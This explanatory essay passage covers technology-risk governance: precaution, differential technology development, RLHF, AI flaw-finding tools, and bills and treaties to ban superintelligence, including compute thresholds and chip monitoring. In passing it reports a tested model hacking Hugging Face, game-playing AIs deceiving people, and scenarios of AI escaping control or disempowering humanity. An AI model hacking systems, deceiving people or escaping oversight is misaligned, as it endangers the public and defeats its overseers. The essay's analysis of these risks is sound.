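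Defenders of the principle reply that this objection defeats only a careless version of it. The philosopher Daniel Steel, for instance, proposes that a precaution must pass the same test that justifies it, so a government may not ban a substance because of a slight chance of disaster if the ban carries a similar chance of one. This removes the contradiction, but it requires officials to compare the risks of acting and not acting, which is most of what Sunstein wanted. Sunstein also supports special precautions against catastrophes, so he and Steel disagree less than their labels suggest.

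Max More, the critic of Joy's relinquishment, wrote a "proactionary principle" in 2004 as a direct alternative. It treats the freedom to innovate as highly valuable and puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. More says they should count the benefits people would lose, use scientific evidence instead of popular fears, and choose measures in proportion to the danger. He would also put known threats ahead of hypothetical ones.

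The strong precautionary principle would have stopped IVF in 1971, whereas More's principle would have let it proceed. In 1974 the strong principle would have led to the better decision, because it would have restricted CFCs. Because the damage to ozone was still hypothetical, a government following More's order of priorities would have had good grounds to leave spray cans alone until 1985. In 1930 both principles would probably have allowed CFCs, since the only known danger came from the gases that CFCs replaced.

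The two cases also differ in ways that a simple rule about the burden of proof leaves out. If early IVF had gone badly, it would have hurt a small number of families, and doctors could have stopped. CFCs exposed everyone on Earth, and the gas would stay in the air for decades after production ended. Most spray-can CFCs were easy to give up, because a pump or another gas would do, while many infertile couples had no substitute for IVF. A regulator who asked how far a mistake would spread, how long it would take to undo and what people would have to give up could have reached the right answer in both 1971 and 1974, without knowing whether either fear was justified.

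## Speeding up protective technologies

Giving up CFCs was easier because chemists could offer replacements. Differential technology development aims to rely less on such luck by influencing the order in which technologies arrive, so that protective ones come before dangerous ones. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* traces the idea to the Mohists of ancient China, who tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbours and also taught cities how to withstand a siege.

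### Why the order matters

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom argued that society probably cannot prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential, at least if it needs no rare materials or big factories. A ban that is sometimes broken may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach could be fatal when the banned technology is machines that copy themselves in the wild. He thought people had more control over when technologies arrive than over whether they do, and recommended slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up the beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biology, this meant promoting vaccines, drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons.

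Bostrom later stated the assumption behind this as the technological completion conjecture. According to the version in his 2014 book, quoted in the forum post *Differential technological development*, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless research effectively stops. Like von Neumann's claim, the conjecture is about the long run. Bostrom's advice makes sense under the weaker assumption that some bans will eventually fail.

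He also noticed that scientists use the conjecture selectively. When a government proposes to cut their funding, they say the work will happen anyway, but they never give this as a reason to refuse an increase.

Suppose a weapon will arrive in 10 years and the defence against it in 14, with a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe in each year between. The total risk is then about 19 per cent (1 − 0.95⁴). If research brings the defence forward by three years, only one unprotected year remains and the risk falls to 5 per cent. Delaying the weapon by three years would have the same effect. If the research also brought the weapon forward by two years, there would be three unprotected years and the risk would be 14 per cent, still lower than 19. Research on defence raises the risk only if it speeds up the weapon more than the defence.

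### Safety, defence and substitutes

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues developed Bostrom's idea into a principle for governments and funders in a 2022 preprint. They call a technology risk-increasing if it does gradual harm or could cause a catastrophe, and they distinguish three kinds of technology that reduce the risk:

- Safety technologies modify the dangerous technology, like the coded locks that the United States began fitting to nuclear weapons in the 1960s.
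- Defensive technologies leave it as it is but reduce the harm, as a vaccine does.
- Substitutes provide similar benefits with less risk, like solar panels in place of coal.

The peer-reviewed version, Sandbrink et al. (2024), in *Risk-sensitive innovation*, changed the principle's name but kept these categories.

The categories matter because they depend on different people. A safety technology works only if whoever owns the dangerous technology uses it. Sandberg notes that the American military resented the coded locks and may have set the codes to all zeros. A defence works without the attacker's cooperation. A substitute has to be cheap or good enough for people to switch, which sustained spending can achieve, as it did over decades with solar power. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20 per cent with every doubling of total shipments, so ten doublings reduce it by about 89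 per cent.

Encryption is Sandberg's clearest example of developing a defence before the threat. A powerful enough quantum computer could break most of the encryption now in use. Cryptographers have known this since 1994, and the American standards agency published its first replacements in August 2024, before anybody had built such a machine. But spies can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later, so the defence may have come too late for secrets that must last for decades.

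### Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, turned the idea into a political position in his November 2023 essay "My techno-optimism", which Fortune (2023) describes as a response to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen. Buterin called his position d/acc. The "acc" stands for "acceleration" and the "d" for several words, mainly "defensive" and "decentralised".

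He divides defence into four categories. Physical defence includes sturdy infrastructure, and biological defence includes vaccines and clean indoor air. Cyber defence protects computers. Information defence helps people judge disputed claims. One example is Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X attach corrections to misleading posts.

Buterin differs most from Bostrom on decentralisation. Bostrom listed surveillance in 2002 among the technologies worth promoting, whereas Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, worries that a central authority can itself be the source of the danger. He mentions that government-funded research may have caused the covid-19 pandemic, and that the World Health Organization was slow to accept that the virus was airborne. He also argues that free societies do best where defence is easy, because people who can protect themselves don't need a powerful protector.

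Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that people stop without compulsion. Most buildings filter their air, and pocket testers detect the virus. The outbreak dies out because 60 per cent of people wear a mask when their tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected. This is possible, but it depends heavily on the filters. If those 60 per cent infected nobody and the other 40 per cent behaved as usual, the outbreak would shrink only if filtering had already cut the number of people each patient infects to below 2.5 (1 ÷ 0.4). Masks would also protect their wearers, so somewhat weaker filtering would be enough.

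### How to classify a candidate

To speed up protective technologies, society first has to identify them, which again means sorting good technologies from evil ones. It helps to ask who can use a technology, whether it helps attackers or defenders more, and what it makes easier to build next.

An air filter does well on all three. Anybody can use one, it is hard to hurt someone with it, and research on filters mostly leads to better filters. A cheap desktop DNA printer is more worrying. It would help vaccine researchers, but it could also help somebody avoid the checks DNA suppliers run on orders, and it would make many other biological experiments easier.

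Experts can easily get the last question wrong. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied how surfaces reflect radar waves. Soviet censors saw no military value in the work and let him publish it. According to Sandberg, American engineers translated his book and used it to develop stealth aircraft.

The physicist Michael Nielsen doubts that the category of defensive technology is defined well enough to be useful. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), he reports that some thoughtful people call a technology "obviously" defensive while others call the same technology "obviously" offensive, and he gives five examples.

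| Technology | Why it might be protective | Why it might be dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear missiles that would survive a first strike | They deter an attack | They can destroy a country |
| Missile shield | It stops incoming missiles | Its owner can strike first with less fear of retaliation |
| Brain-computer interface | It may help people keep up with AI | Companies or governments may use it to influence people |
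| Vaccine | It prevents disease | An attacker can protect his own side before releasing a germ |
| Geoengineering | It may limit global warming | It may disrupt the monsoon in India |

The category still has some use despite these examples. Nielsen himself thinks vaccines are protective on balance, and he considers flame-retardant building materials a clear case. But he thinks independent people need to re-evaluate the label regularly.

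Superintelligence shows how much opinion can change about which technologies are protective. In 2002 Bostrom wanted it developed early because it could speed up defences against dangerous nanotechnology. Nielsen points out that superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders, and he suspects that few people would now call work on it protective. He still finds it plausible that society will need superintelligence to develop its defences.

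McAleese (2022) guesses in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that each extra year of safety research would lower the risk of catastrophe from superintelligence by about one percentage point. He compares this with the risk from natural disasters such as asteroid strikes, which is about 1 in 10,000 per century, or 0.0001 per cent per year. Even if his guess were 1,000 times too high, natural disasters would still be a poor reason to hurry the development of superintelligence. The case for getting superintelligence early therefore depends on how dangerous other human inventions are.

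### Training on human feedback

In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to teach software a goal that is hard to write down. A person watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and chose the better clip in each pair. A second program learned to predict these choices, and the robot learned by trial and error to earn high scores from that program. It learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. This was safety research, meant to prevent accidents in which an AI system pursues a badly specified goal.

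OpenAI then applied the method to language models. In early 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. When asked to be respectful, the new models produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic answers than GPT-3. That November OpenAI released ChatGPT, trained with much the same method, and other companies hurried to release their own chatbots.

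Training on human feedback is a safety technology in Sandbrink's sense, because it makes the model behave better. But anyone who can train a language model can use it to make the model follow their preferences, whatever they are. It also made chatbots pleasant enough to sell, which attracted money for more powerful models. Whether it was protective overall depends on how much it sped up safety compared with everything else.

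Christiano defended the work in 2023, arguing that training models to imitate good examples worked nearly as well, so companies would soon have had successful products anyway. He thought that if researchers had held the method back, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would have been more abrupt when they caught on. This is a reasonable argument that the method brought the boom forward by months rather than many years, though it can't be tested.

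Companies got the full commercial benefit, but the safety benefit is limited by how well people can judge answers. Someone choosing between two answers they don't understand may reward the more convincing one. Researchers were still working on that problem years after ChatGPT's release.

### AI that finds software flaws

Attackers and defenders look for software flaws in much the same way, but defenders repair the flaws and attackers exploit them. The same AI tool for finding flaws can therefore be protective or dangerous, depending on who gets it first.

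Suppose a program has 100 flaws and a tool finds each with 90 per cent probability. An attacker who gets the tool first will find about 90. If the program's maker searches first and repairs everything it finds, about 10 flaws remain, and an attacker will find about 9 of them. With a tool that finds only half the flaws, the maker's head start reduces the number an attacker finds from 50 to 25. A head start therefore helps more when the tool is better, provided the maker can keep up with the repairs.

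Two AI developers acted on this logic in 2026. In February OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets people who verify their identity use its models for security work with fewer restrictions, and offered $10 million in credits for defensive work. In April Anthropic announced that it would not release its model Claude Mythos Preview to the public because it was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, it instead gave access to about a dozen partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to about 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It promised up to $100 million in model credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

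By Anthropic's own count, the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. The company said more than 99 per cent of the flaws were still unrepaired. Mozilla provided better evidence of a benefit later that month, when it reported that one new version of its Firefox browser fixed 271 flaws the model had found. But these figures don't measure how many attacks were prevented.

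Finding software flaws faster helps less if people are slow to fix them. In 2017 criminals used a flaw to steal the personal data of about 147 million people from the credit agency Equifax, two months after a fix became available. Publishing a fix can also show attackers where the flaw was, so anyone who doesn't install it may be worse off.

Restricted access also works only if unauthorised users are kept out. Within weeks of Anthropic's announcement, Bloomberg reported that a small group of them had got into Mythos Preview through a contractor's systems. Defenders would lose their head start anyway once another developer released a similar model. Until then, large firms benefit first, and a small hospital has to wait for its suppliers. Restricted access is defensive but hardly decentralised, because a company decides who counts as a defender.

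### Who pays for defence

Many defences benefit people who don't pay for them. A theatre that cleans its air also protects the families of its audience, but it can't charge those families. Buterin wrote in 2023 that maximising profit would not necessarily fund the right technologies. Nielsen agrees but complains that Buterin didn't specify how markets should change. Buterin's 2025 essay partly answers this by suggesting that the owners of equipment could be liable if an AI hacks into it and uses it to cause a catastrophe. That would give owners a strong reason to pay for security, though it would also punish owners who fell victim to a very skilled attack.

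Governments can pay for protective technologies directly. The American defence research agency DARPA ran a two-year AI Cyber Challenge with $29.5 million in prizes, which ended in August 2025. In the final, seven teams' systems searched widely used open-source software without human help. They found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers hadn't known about. The teams agreed to publish their systems for anybody to use. Attackers could use them too, but a system that also writes repairs is more useful to a defender.

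Britain's AI Security Institute opened the Alignment Project, a fund for research on keeping AI systems under control, in July 2025. The fund started with £15 million and had grown to about £27 million by February 2026, when it announced grants to 60 projects. The research will take longer to judge, because no one can create misaligned superintelligences to test whether the grant-holders' methods catch them.

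Sandberg sees an advantage in having many funders, because a good protective project needs only one of them to recognise its value, whereas a ban fails if one developer breaks it. If each of ten funders independently has a 20 per cent chance of supporting the project, the chance that at least one does is 89 per cent (1 − 0.8¹⁰). But a harmful project is just as likely to get funding if each funder has a 20 per cent chance of mistaking it for a protective one.

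### When attack has the advantage

In some fields, defenders may lose however much they spend. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, are pessimistic about defensive acceleration because biological weapons, for example, appear much easier to make than to defend against. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, uses the term "dominant recipes for ruin" for the worst cases, which are cheap, simple ways to cause a catastrophe that are extremely difficult to stop whatever other technologies exist. If someone found an easy way to make a large black hole on Earth, the only protection would be to suppress the science leading to it. He considers that example implausible but takes self-replicating machines more seriously.

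Defending against a pathogen can cost far more than making one. Reconstructing horsepox cost about $100,000, while the American government spent roughly $18 billion on its crash programme for covid-19 vaccines. But defenders include almost everybody, so they can afford to spend vastly more than attackers. Some defences also work against many threats at once. An air filter removes new germs as well as old ones, so it can protect people while a vaccine is still being developed.

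These replies are weaker where the whole natural world needs protection. Filters and antibiotics would not save a forest from mirror bacteria. Where no defence is possible, the unprotected period never ends, and society can only delay the danger or prevent it. If the completion conjecture is also true, prevention will eventually fail, which is why Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis leads him to consider policing.

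Nielsen therefore thinks Bostrom was too dismissive of bans in 2002, since a ban can be useful even if some people evade it. Sandberg's survey of past bans partly supports this. He finds that none was completely effective, but that bans can work when a technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority can decide and enforce. Training the most powerful AI needs such facilities, at least for now, but many people clearly want the technology.

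Sandberg also warns that the protective strategy works less well for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are hard to predict. Language models are a prime example, so AI may be one of the hardest fields in which to rely on differential development alone.

### A brake in reserve

The criticism Buterin found most compelling was that there may not be enough time. Defences such as clean air in every building could take decades, but some people expect superintelligence within about six years. If they are right, society also has to slow the development of dangerous technologies.

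In 2025 Buterin responded by proposing to make users, developers and companies that offer AI services legally liable for the harm AI does. If he became convinced something stronger was needed, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years at a critical moment. He thinks a year of work in "wartime mode" could be worth a hundred years of complacency. He offers no evidence for that figure, and it would hold only if people used the year well.

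One way to build this brake would be to put a special chip in industrial AI hardware, but not in home computers. The hardware would run only if it received signatures every week from three international bodies, at least one of them independent of any military. Nobody could authorise one machine without authorising them all, so governments couldn't quietly exempt their friends. But any one of the three bodies could stop all this hardware by refusing to sign or by losing its key.

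The lock would also do little at first, because hardware that companies had already bought would lack it. If the stock of AI hardware doubled every ten months and every new machine had the lock, unlocked machines would still make up 10 per cent of the total after 33 months. Governments would have to require the lock nearly three years before they could use it to make a 90 per cent cut.

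## Bills and treaties to ban superintelligence

Buterin wanted an emergency brake on AI development. Others want to ban superintelligence before anyone gets close enough to need one. Depending on the proposal, the ban would apply to a level of capability, a combination of traits, an amount of computation or a line of research.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on technological risks, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Its signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry. The prohibition is a moratorium, because it would end once there was both strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that developers would build superintelligence safely and controllably.

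The institute defines superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. Few people would say that any system of 2026 meets this definition.

The first condition could create the same trap as the early argument against IVF. If scientists can learn whether superintelligence is safe only by building it, a ban would prevent them from ever reaching a consensus that it is. They may be able to learn enough from weaker systems, but methods that control a weak system might fail on a stronger one. The trap is a weaker objection to banning superintelligence than it was to banning IVF, because a failure might harm everyone. The Statement is also too short to explain how governments would enforce the prohibition or who would decide that scientists had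 reached a consensus.

### Tool AI

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the institute, proposed a more detailed limit in his essay *Keep the Future Human* (March 2025). He wants to stop systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He calls a system with only one or two of these traits tool AI, and he would let developers keep building it under rules that get stricter as the traits accumulate. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is highly intelligent but does only one job. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. The chatbots of 2023 were general and fairly intelligent but did little without a person's instructions.

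Aguirre believes tool AI can provide most of what people want from AI, including new medicines. To stop developers from going beyond tool AI, he proposes capping training at 10²⁷ operations and running speed at 10²⁰ operations per second. Countries could lift these caps by international agreement.

Autonomy is the weak point of this division because it is easy to add. Within weeks of GPT-4's release in March 2023, hobbyists had written a program called AutoGPT that fed the model's answers back to it as new instructions and let it search the web. It worked badly, but only because the model was not yet good enough. A company could sell a general, intelligent tool with little autonomy, and its customers could add more themselves.

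Customers also have a reason to do so. The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that AI agents would outcompete tools, because tools that wait for human approval are slower and more expensive. Eric Drexler, the nanotechnology pioneer, replied in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people could get very broad abilities from many separate services, each with a limited task. This arrangement is possible, but a law would have to protect it from competitors who combined the services.

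### A draft treaty

The most detailed treaty text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that has warned about superintelligence since the 2000s. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Further training of existing models would have a separate cap of 10²³ operations, because developers could otherwise get around the ban by improving old models.

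Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s (Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2023) would have to keep the chips in a registered facility that inspectors could monitor. Existing models could continue to run there. If a country broke the rules, or refused to join and continued the prohibited activities, members could respond with measures up to sabotage and military force.

The treaty would also ban some research, including work on more efficient training methods and on methods that would defeat inspection. This is the closest modern equivalent of Joy's relinquishment, because it restricts knowledge as well as machines. Scher and colleagues think the agreement would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it immediately, but they admit that the political will does not exist. By December 2026 no government had adopted the draft.

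### The American and British bills

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House bill, H.R. 10538, the next day.

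The Act combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a moratorium on "advanced" AI, which it defines as any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. According to The Standard, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems during the moratorium, or deploy any they had not already released. The moratorium would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set safety rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). It would also have to submit plans before starting development and get approval before releasing the result (Roll Call, 2026, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*).

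People who recklessly break some of the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years. In their press release, republished as Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the sponsors threaten companies with a "corporate death penalty" and promise that the department will supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Destroying a file on a disk is feasible, but destroying a running system that fits the Act's definition is much less plausible, because part of that definition describes an AI able to disempower humanity.

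The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a related bill introduced by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, is less restrictive and has a higher threshold, which Congress Docket gives as 10²⁶ operations. It would set up a federal programme to evaluate advanced AI. Another Sanders bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI Data Center Moratorium*, targets data centres instead of models. Its findings include Bill Gates's prediction that humans "won't be needed for most things".

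*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported in September that a UK bill sought to ban superintelligent AI. The bill could matter more than Britain's share of the world's computing power suggests, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. But bills without ministers' support rarely get enough parliamentary time to pass, and Britain had no such ban in force in December 2026.

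| Proposal | What it would stop | Limit on training (operations) | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Developing superintelligence | None | Scientific consensus on safety, and strong public support |
| Aguirre's essay | Systems with high autonomy, generality and intelligence | 10²⁷ | An international agreement to lift the cap |
| Draft treaty | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | 10²⁴ | Evidence that development can proceed safely |
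| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence permanently, advanced AI temporarily | 10²⁵, for the moratorium only | For the moratorium, a staffed department with rules; for the ban, only a new law |

The numerical limits on computation differ by a factor of 1,000, even though their proponents fear much the same thing. Nobody knows how much computation superintelligence would require, so each limit reflects how large a safety margin its proponents want and how much useful AI they would give up for it.

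Neither American bill had left committee by late November 2026. Unpassed bills lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will have to start again. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, which may improve the sponsors' prospects. Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the original sponsors, wants her party to make the ban a priority from the first day. President Trump could still veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. According to The Standard, one of his executive orders rules out mandatory licensing before the release of new models.

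### The American definition, clause by clause

The Act defines superintelligence in two ways and bans any system that meets either definition. The first covers AI that exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks.

"Human" could mean the average adult, a competent professional or the best person in the world. In 2024 OpenAI's model o1 scored higher than people with doctorates on a test of graduate-level science questions, where an average adult would have had to guess nearly all the answers. Several existing models might qualify as superintelligent if courts compared them with the average adult, but probably none would if the comparison were with the best specialist in each field.

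The word "performance" raises a similar difficulty. A model that beats scientists in an exam may still be unable to do their jobs, which involve choosing a problem and noticing when an experiment has gone wrong. Leading models did badly on METR's tests of judgment. A prosecutor could cite exam results to argue that a model falls under the ban, while a defence lawyer could argue that it doesn't because it can't do a scientist's job.

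"Most" presumably means more than half. If there are 100 domains, an AI that exceeds humans in 51 of them counts as a superintelligence, however badly it does in the other 49. Whether an AI qualifies also depends on how the domains are divided. Superhuman ability in mathematics counts as one domain if mathematics is listed as a whole, and as 20 if each branch is listed separately. The Statement avoids this problem by requiring superiority on essentially all tasks. Under the Act, a system could count as a superintelligence while falling far short of what the Statement's signatories had in mind.

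The second definition covers AI able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors' press release lists overthrowing the federal government as one way of doing this. No existing system is known to be close to having this ability. In July 2026 a model that OpenAI was testing hacked the AI company Hugging Face, which is alarming but takes far less capability than overthrowing a government.

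As with Bostrom's black balls, the danger depends partly on the state of the world, so an AI could stop meeting this definition just because power stations improved their security. Nobody can safely test the full capability by letting a system try, so regulators would have to infer it from tests of separate skills, such as hacking, persuasion and weapons design, and judge whether together they add up to a threat.

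The definition also became narrower in the three weeks before the sponsors introduced the Act. Sanders and Casar's early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered AI that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that match or exceed those of humans across a broad range of domains. The press release that accompanied the bill omitted "match" and "can easily be modified" and replaced "a broad range" with "most".

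Dropping "match" mattered immediately. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its model Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence (AGI) (Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026)). AGI usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Under the early wording, Brockman would have come close to admitting that OpenAI was selling a superintelligence, but the later wording would allow a system that only equals people.

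Dropping "can easily be modified" would let a developer train a system that needs only a little more work to exceed human performance, then leave that work to somebody else. AutoGPT showed how quickly others might do it.

### Warning signs that existing models already show

The Act partly closes this gap by covering what it calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Existing systems are much more likely to fall under these provisions than under either definition of superintelligence.

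Some AI programs can deceive people but have no prospect of taking over the world. Pluribus beat professional poker players in 2019, partly by bluffing, and Meta's Cicero played the board game Diplomacy at a high level in 2022 and sometimes misled its allies. Some modern agents keep notes that change how they behave later, which could count as modifying their own functions. Almost any competent chemistry assistant gives a would-be poisoner a little help, as a university library does.

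The Act has criminal penalties, and American courts may strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids, even if a sensible regulator would look for serious cases and ignore poker. The Supreme Court struck down part of a federal law on repeat offenders for this reason in 2015. The sponsors could reduce the risk by having the department publish specific tests, with a pass mark for each, before anybody could go to prison, though the tests would then matter more than the definition.

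Accounts of the Act also differ on how strictly it treats these characteristics. Roll Call calls it a ban on systems that display them, whereas Stan reports that the official summary lists a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* says that the department could order a dangerous system to be disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled, and that the Act would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. The difference matters for a poker program, because a ban would make its owner a criminal, whereas an order to modify it would be pointless but harmless.

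### A line at 10²⁵ operations

The moratorium avoids most of these disputes because operations are much easier to count than domains. The total is roughly the number of chips multiplied by their actual speed and the length of the training run. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so a model from 2023 exceeds the limit. By mid-2025 Epoch had identified more than 30 such models, and it estimated that the largest, xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

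The line is therefore about one-fiftieth the size of the largest training run of 2025. That is far too low to identify superintelligence, but a temporary halt needs a margin of safety. The drawback is that the margin covers most of the general-purpose models people use every day. Released models could stay on sale, but their developers could not change them. If a developer discovered that an old model was helping people make nerve gas, it could withdraw the model or filter the answers, but retraining the model to refuse would violate a literal ban on modification. Any version of the Act that passes should allow safety repairs.

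A bigger problem is that researchers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less computation. Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, it falls by a factor of nearly three each year, though their uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months gives yearly factors from 5.3 down to 1.8.

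If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the same capability needs a tenth of the computation after 1/log₁₀(g) years. This takes about 2.1 years if g is 3, and 1.3 years if it is 6. Applied to GPT-4, these rates give:

| Years after GPT-4 | Operations to match it, at 3 times a year | Operations to match it, at 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 7 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²⁴ |
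| 2 | 2 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 7 × 10²³ | 9 × 10²² |
| 4 | 2 × 10²³ | 2 × 10²² |

At either rate, a developer could legally have trained an equivalent of GPT-4 within a year of its release. After four years, even the draft treaty's much lower cap of 10²⁴ would allow it.

A moratorium on the Act's terms would have stopped GPT-4 but allowed a stronger model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek trained V3, released in December 2024, with about 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations, a sixth of the figure for GPT-4, and it did better than the GPT-4 of 2023 on most tests. A month later DeepSeek released R1, which was built on V3 and rivalled o1 in mathematics and programming. Even with the extra training, R1 stayed well under 10²⁵ operations.

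The sponsors anticipated some of this by having the department's secretary adjust the threshold every year. If efficiency tripled every year, the secretary would have to divide the limit by three each year to keep the permitted capability constant, which would bring it to about 4 × 10²² operations after five years. Sixteen H100s running at 40 per cent of full speed could do that many in ten or eleven weeks, so a rule that at first applied to a few dozen companies would by then apply to university departments.

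These calculations may exaggerate how quickly a limit on training computation becomes less effective. Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), found that much of the gain in efficiency appears only when developers train large models, and that small models have improved far less. If so, a cap on large runs would also slow the progress that undermines the cap. But a count of training operations leaves out the computation a model uses after training. Models such as o1 give better answers when given more time, so two systems with the same training can differ greatly in ability.

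This is why the draft treaty restricts research. At a gain of three times a year, a fixed cap would permit the equivalent of 243 times as much computation after five years. If the research ban slowed the gain to 1.2 times a year, the increase would be only 2.5 times. The cap would then last for decades, but enforcing it would mean policing what researchers study as well as which chips they buy.

The Act's moratorium could also last a long time. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but the bureau took a year to open and three years to get a Senate-confirmed director. A new department might take as long, and government offices are rarely "fully staffed". A president who supported the halt could prolong it by leaving posts empty, while an opponent could quickly fill them with people who would write weak rules.

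### Finding the chips

Enforcing any limit on computation requires knowing who has the chips and how they are using them. The best chips, like uranium, come from very few producers, which makes them easier to track. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Inspectors could register new chips as they leave the factory, much as the Acheson-Lilienthal report of 1946 proposed controlling uranium from the mine onwards.

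Chips that people had already bought would be harder to locate. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, despite American export controls. At 40 per cent of full speed, 10,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in about a month. They would use roughly 14 megawatts, as much as a medium-sized factory. Satellites can easily spot a data centre that uses 1,000 megawatts, but one that uses 14 could be in any large industrial building.

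Lowering the limit from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ operations would offset about two years of efficiency improvements, but inspectors would have to find sites a tenth the size. A run of 10²⁴ operations takes a month with only 1,000 chips and 1.4 megawatts. The draft treaty's 16-chip rule addresses this by requiring registration of almost every serious machine. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

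An evader could split one training run across many unregistered groups of chips connected over the internet. Training this way is slower because the chips have to keep exchanging results, but in 2024 Prime Intellect trained a model on machines across three continents, using about 6 × 10²² operations. The draft treaty would forbid research that makes such training easier.

Inspectors would also have to know what registered chips were doing, since the same chip can train a forbidden model or run a permitted one. Training a large model requires very fast links between thousands of chips, while running one requires fast links only within small groups. Engineers could restrict the links between groups, and inspectors could check the cables. Other ideas, such as chips that keep a tamper-proof record of their work, still need development. Verification looks feasible for the largest sites, partly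 feasible for medium-sized ones and very difficult for scattered hardware. A treaty's effectiveness would therefore depend heavily on whether dangerous AI still required the largest sites.

### Why people want a ban

Supporters of a ban argue that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence and that the first serious failure could leave no chance to recover. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to CBS News. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the institute behind the Statement, told CBS News that people would probably lose control within a few decades if an unrestrained race continued. These are personal judgments, and there is no record of similar events from which to calculate the risk. But some of the people giving such warnings earn their living from AI. An OpenAI researcher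 and a Google DeepMind engineer were among the employees who endorsed the Act, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

A ban also has to come early to be useful, because a superintelligence that escaped control might leave nobody able to pass one. Governments could wait until CFCs had visibly damaged the ozone layer before banning them, because that damage was slow and reversible.

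Companies find it hard to stop on their own because they may lose customers and staff to competitors. Even those that paused some of their work in 2026 soon had commercial reasons to resume. Casar told reporters that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk. A law that stops every company at once removes the competitive disadvantage of stopping, at least within one country.

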